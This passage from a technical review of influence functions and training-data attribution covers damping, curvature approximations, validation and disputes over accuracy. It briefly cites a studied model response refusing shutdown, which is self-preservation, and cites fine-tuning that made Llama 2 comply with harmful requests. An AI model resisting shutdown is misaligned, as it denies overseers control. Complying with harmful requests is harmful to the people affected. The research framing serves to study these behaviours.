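In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and found text with large effects, both helpful and harmful. In the larger model (152 million parameters), worked examples and simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176" were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5 percent of training blocks as in the corpus. They were similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5 percent, and their average influence score was close to zero.

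The worked examples were useful despite that average. When the researchers continued training from an early checkpoint without any worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably increased the effect. Ranking the positive scores would have shown that this text mattered, but adding up its positive and negative scores would have suggested that it made almost no difference.

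### A response that stays close to the trained model

The influence formula assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss, which is not true of a large neural network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines what the formula approximates in practice, and identifies five reasons why it differs from deleting an example and retraining.

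An influence function's estimate can differ from the result of retraining for five reasons. The formula starts from the finished model, whereas retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum. It also usually includes damping, a term that keeps the parameters from moving far. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so a retrained model may change simply because it trained for longer. The other two reasons are errors in the calculation, which come from extrapolating in a straight line and from approximating the inverse of the Hessian.

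Bae and colleagues define a different target that avoids the first three problems. It is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta_s) \;+\; \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

Here θ_s is the trained model's parameters, and D_i measures how far the predictions on training example i have moved from that model's predictions. The middle term is the loss on the extra copy, weighted by ε, and λ sets the damping strength. The result is a model that has learned a little from the extra copy while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. When ε is zero, the solution is the trained model, even if its training stopped early. This target is called the proximal Bregman response function.

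For networks trained on handwritten digits, they compared influence estimates with this target and with two kinds of retraining. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
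| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so most of the correlations with retraining are too small to distinguish from zero. The correlations with the proximal response are much too high to be due to chance.

A small influence score in the 2023 study, such as 0.1 nats, therefore estimates how much the finished model would respond to one more copy of a sequence while staying close to its current state. It doesn't directly estimate how different the model would be if the sequence had been missing, or present twice, from the start. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss nonlinear changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a sequence contributed to one of these changes, its score could be far below its real effect.

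### Damping, curvature and missing layers

Damping adds λ to the curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. The table shows how far the same pull would move the parameters in directions with different curvature, with the average curvature scaled to 1.

| Curvature in the direction | Movement without damping | Movement with damping of 0.1 | Reduction |
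|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9.99 | 99.9% |

Damping hardly changes movement in steep directions but sharply limits it in flat ones, where a single rare sequence can have a large influence. In the previous section's formula for one direction, damping adds Nλ to the denominator:

$$\text{influence of one copy} \approx \frac{g}{r+kc+N\lambda}$$

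Suppose g and c are both 1 and Nλ is 10 (an invented value). Damping then cuts the influence of a sequence with no substitutes from 1 nat to 0.09 nats, but cuts that of one sharing its direction with 1,000 units of curvature from other text by only about 1 percent. Strong damping could therefore make influence look less concentrated and more diffuse than it is, because it reduces the largest influences most.

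The curvature is also approximate. EK-FAC, the method used in the 2023 study, treats the network's layers as independent. Within each layer, it estimates the main directions of curvature under simplifying assumptions, then measures how steep the loss is along each one. For the largest models, the study also divided each layer into blocks and treated them as independent.

Treating layers as independent can make an influence score too high or too low. Suppose two layers have one parameter each, both with a curvature of 1, and the Hessian entry linking them is 0.8. If the gradients for the training sequence and the query both push the two parameters up by the same amount, the exact score is 1.11, but the independent-layer approximation gives 2. If both push one parameter up and the other down by that amount, the exact score is 10, and the approximation still gives 2.

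EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so the total score is the sum of the scores from each layer. Including the layers that the 2023 study left out could therefore raise or lower the total. If the missing layers contributed half as much as the others, in the same direction, a score of 0.1 nats would become 0.15.

An error of that size would matter little for the response in which the model refuses to be shut down, because a score of 0.1 nats is about 1/450 of the response's information content. Missing layers are very unlikely to make an estimate 450 times too small. Damping could make it far too small in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but mainly for text with few substitutes elsewhere in the corpus.

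### How the 2023 estimates were validated

Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the proximal response rather than with the results of retraining. Retraining would have taken too much compute, and according to Bae and colleagues, the scores don't approximate its results. Grosse and colleagues used small regression and image datasets and the 810-million-parameter language model, for which they tested five queries. For each comparison, they calculated the Pearson correlation over 500 training examples.

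EK-FAC performed about as well as LiSSA, an older and much slower way of applying the inverse Hessian. Both matched the proximal response more closely than a simple product of the two gradients did, which ignores curvature. In the language model, the sequences ranked highest by this simple product had no noticeable relationship to the query, so how a method treats curvature affects which text appears influential.

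Correlation with the true values can't confirm the size of the scores, because it would be exactly the same if all the estimates were 100 times too small. It is also a weak check on concentration. Suppose four sequences have true influences of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a method estimates them as 1, 4, 9 and 16. The Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the ranking is perfect, but the top sequence's share of the total rises from 40 to 53 percent.

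The 500 training examples also provide little evidence about the most influential text. The power laws in the 2023 study describe the top 0.01 percent of sequences, and a random sample of 500 would contain one of these only about one time in 20. The language model in the validation was the smallest of the four, while the evidence for small individual influences came from the largest.

Bae and colleagues measured the size of each difference in smaller networks, using the distance between the networks' outputs. In most of these networks, the errors from extrapolation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller than the other three differences. However, the study used LiSSA, and its largest language model had only two layers.

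Chang and colleagues trained large language models for one step and measured the change in an answer's probability directly, and that change was also small. Their test is more informative about the size of influence than an estimate from a formula.

### Effects smaller than training noise

Even a perfect estimate for one model may not apply to another model trained on the same data, because training noise can be much larger than the effect of one sequence.

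In the invented case at the start, the top sequence had an influence of 0.0024 nats, and the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. If the noise is normally distributed, a model trained with an extra copy of that sequence would give the completion a higher probability than a model trained without it only about 51.4 percent of the time. A group of 10,000 such sequences could still have an obvious effect, because their influences can add up while the noise in a single run stays the same.

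*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes this randomness part of the definition of influence. It treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines a training example's influence as the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without that example. The difference can be in the average output, its variance, or the distribution as a whole.

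A training example can matter without changing the average prediction much. In one study's simple regression, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another made predictions vary much more from run to run. Ordinary influence would rank the second point low. The study also shows that influence functions emerge from this analysis of repeated training runs after long training, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

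Concentration may also depend on the individual run. Lee and colleagues scored the same training blocks in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so a block that was influential in one run was hardly more likely than other blocks to be influential in another.

Averaging over runs could make concentration much lower if the most influential sequences differ from run to run. Suppose the top 1 percent of sequences have 40 percent of the positive influence in each run, with the rest spread evenly, but the top group is completely different every time. The top 1 percent would have about 20 percent of the influence averaged over two runs, and less than 5 percent over ten.

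Real web text is probably more consistent between runs than this. Many of the arithmetic blocks were interchangeable because a model learns much the same thing from one worked sum as from another, so which blocks matter may be due to chance. A page about the right subject has fewer substitutes. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the overall importance of each type of text did carry over between runs.

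*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* also replaces a single set of parameters with a distribution, but for a different purpose. A neural network's Hessian often has no inverse, because some directions are completely flat. If the probability of each set of parameters falls exponentially with its total training loss, a standard result gives the influence without an inverse:

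$$\text{influence of one copy} \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\theta),\,L(z,\theta)\big)$$

A sequence has a positive influence if parameters that predict it better also tend to make the completion more probable. The method estimates this by sampling parameters near one trained model, so it avoids the approximations in EK-FAC but doesn't account for differences between separate training runs. In the paper's tests, it matched the best conventional influence functions, so useful scores don't depend on one treatment of curvature. These tests are weaker evidence about the size of influences, because methods can perform equally well in them and still give scores on different scales.

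### The dispute over accuracy

Some researchers doubt that influence functions work in deep learning. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested them on image classifiers of different sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the test image and on training settings such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small.

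Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion after fine-tuning two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones. After fine-tuning on such a mixture, Llama 2 complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with less than 1 percent after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone. So the harmful examples, as a group, were clearly responsible.

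The influence methods often failed to find the harmful training examples. When harmful examples made up half of the data, the top-ranked example for a harmful response was harmful at least 92 percent of the time for Llama 2. When they made up 8 percent, the rate fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent, which is worse than choosing at random. For one response about insider trading, the top-ranked example was advice on recycling paper. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations picked a harmful example 97.7 percent of the time.

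Results below chance suggest a systematic bias and not just random error. One possible cause is that a few harmless examples that the model predicts badly have large gradients, which could rank them above the harmful ones for many queries. The methods did much better on a set of maths problems, where the top-ranked example involved the expected type of calculation in at least 94 percent of cases.

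Li and colleagues blame errors in the approximate inverse, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, because the parameters can change without a matching change in behaviour. They suspect that earlier successes came from favourable case studies.

The tests by Li and colleagues also have limits. They mainly checked whether the top-ranked examples belonged to the expected category. This favours methods that look for similar text, but the experiments with facts showed that the text that most affects an answer often doesn't state it. Li and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and did not test EK-FAC. Their results are a strong reason for caution in using influence scores to find harmful fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence about the 2023 rankings.

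Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions seem fragile because critics compared the scores with the wrong target. In their view, influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers usually want. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also examined both the estimates and the procedures used to validate them. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and presents the proximal response as a classic way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions.

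This defence makes the calculation more credible but narrows the claims it can support. If the estimates approximate the proximal response well, influence on the finished model is spread over many sequences. But the estimates cannot show how much a sequence mattered over the whole of training, so the retraining tests are needed as separate evidence.

### Errors in following the training run

Another approach is to follow the training run and calculate how a small change at one step would affect the final model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked such estimates by removing an example from a single training step and repeating the rest of the run exactly. This keeps the starting parameters and data order fixed, so training noise doesn't hide the effect.

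They found that assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, caused a large error. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which carries over part of earlier updates and scales the step for each parameter separately. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects before and after correcting this.

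| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the estimates remained poor at higher learning rates. They were also less accurate the earlier an example appeared in training, because each later step adds an error to the straight-line extrapolation. The results do not directly measure the error in the 2023 study, which used a different method, but the ordinary influence formula also doesn't account for the optimizer.

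Tracing influence through a long training run can even make the scores meaningless. When Lee and colleagues traced it back through all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter model, the tracked quantity grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. At 0.4 percent, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and almost 45 percent of the blocks had no finite score. Limiting the growth gave every block a finite score, but the predictions then had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with retraining, indistinguishable from chance.

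A tiny change early in training can send a run along a different path, much as a new random seed does, and a slope calculated along the original path doesn't predict where the new one will end. The enormous values therefore don't mean that single blocks controlled the model. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the same method predicted the effects of removing data with a median rank correlation of at least 0.86, but those estimates cover only the text the model saw during each window.
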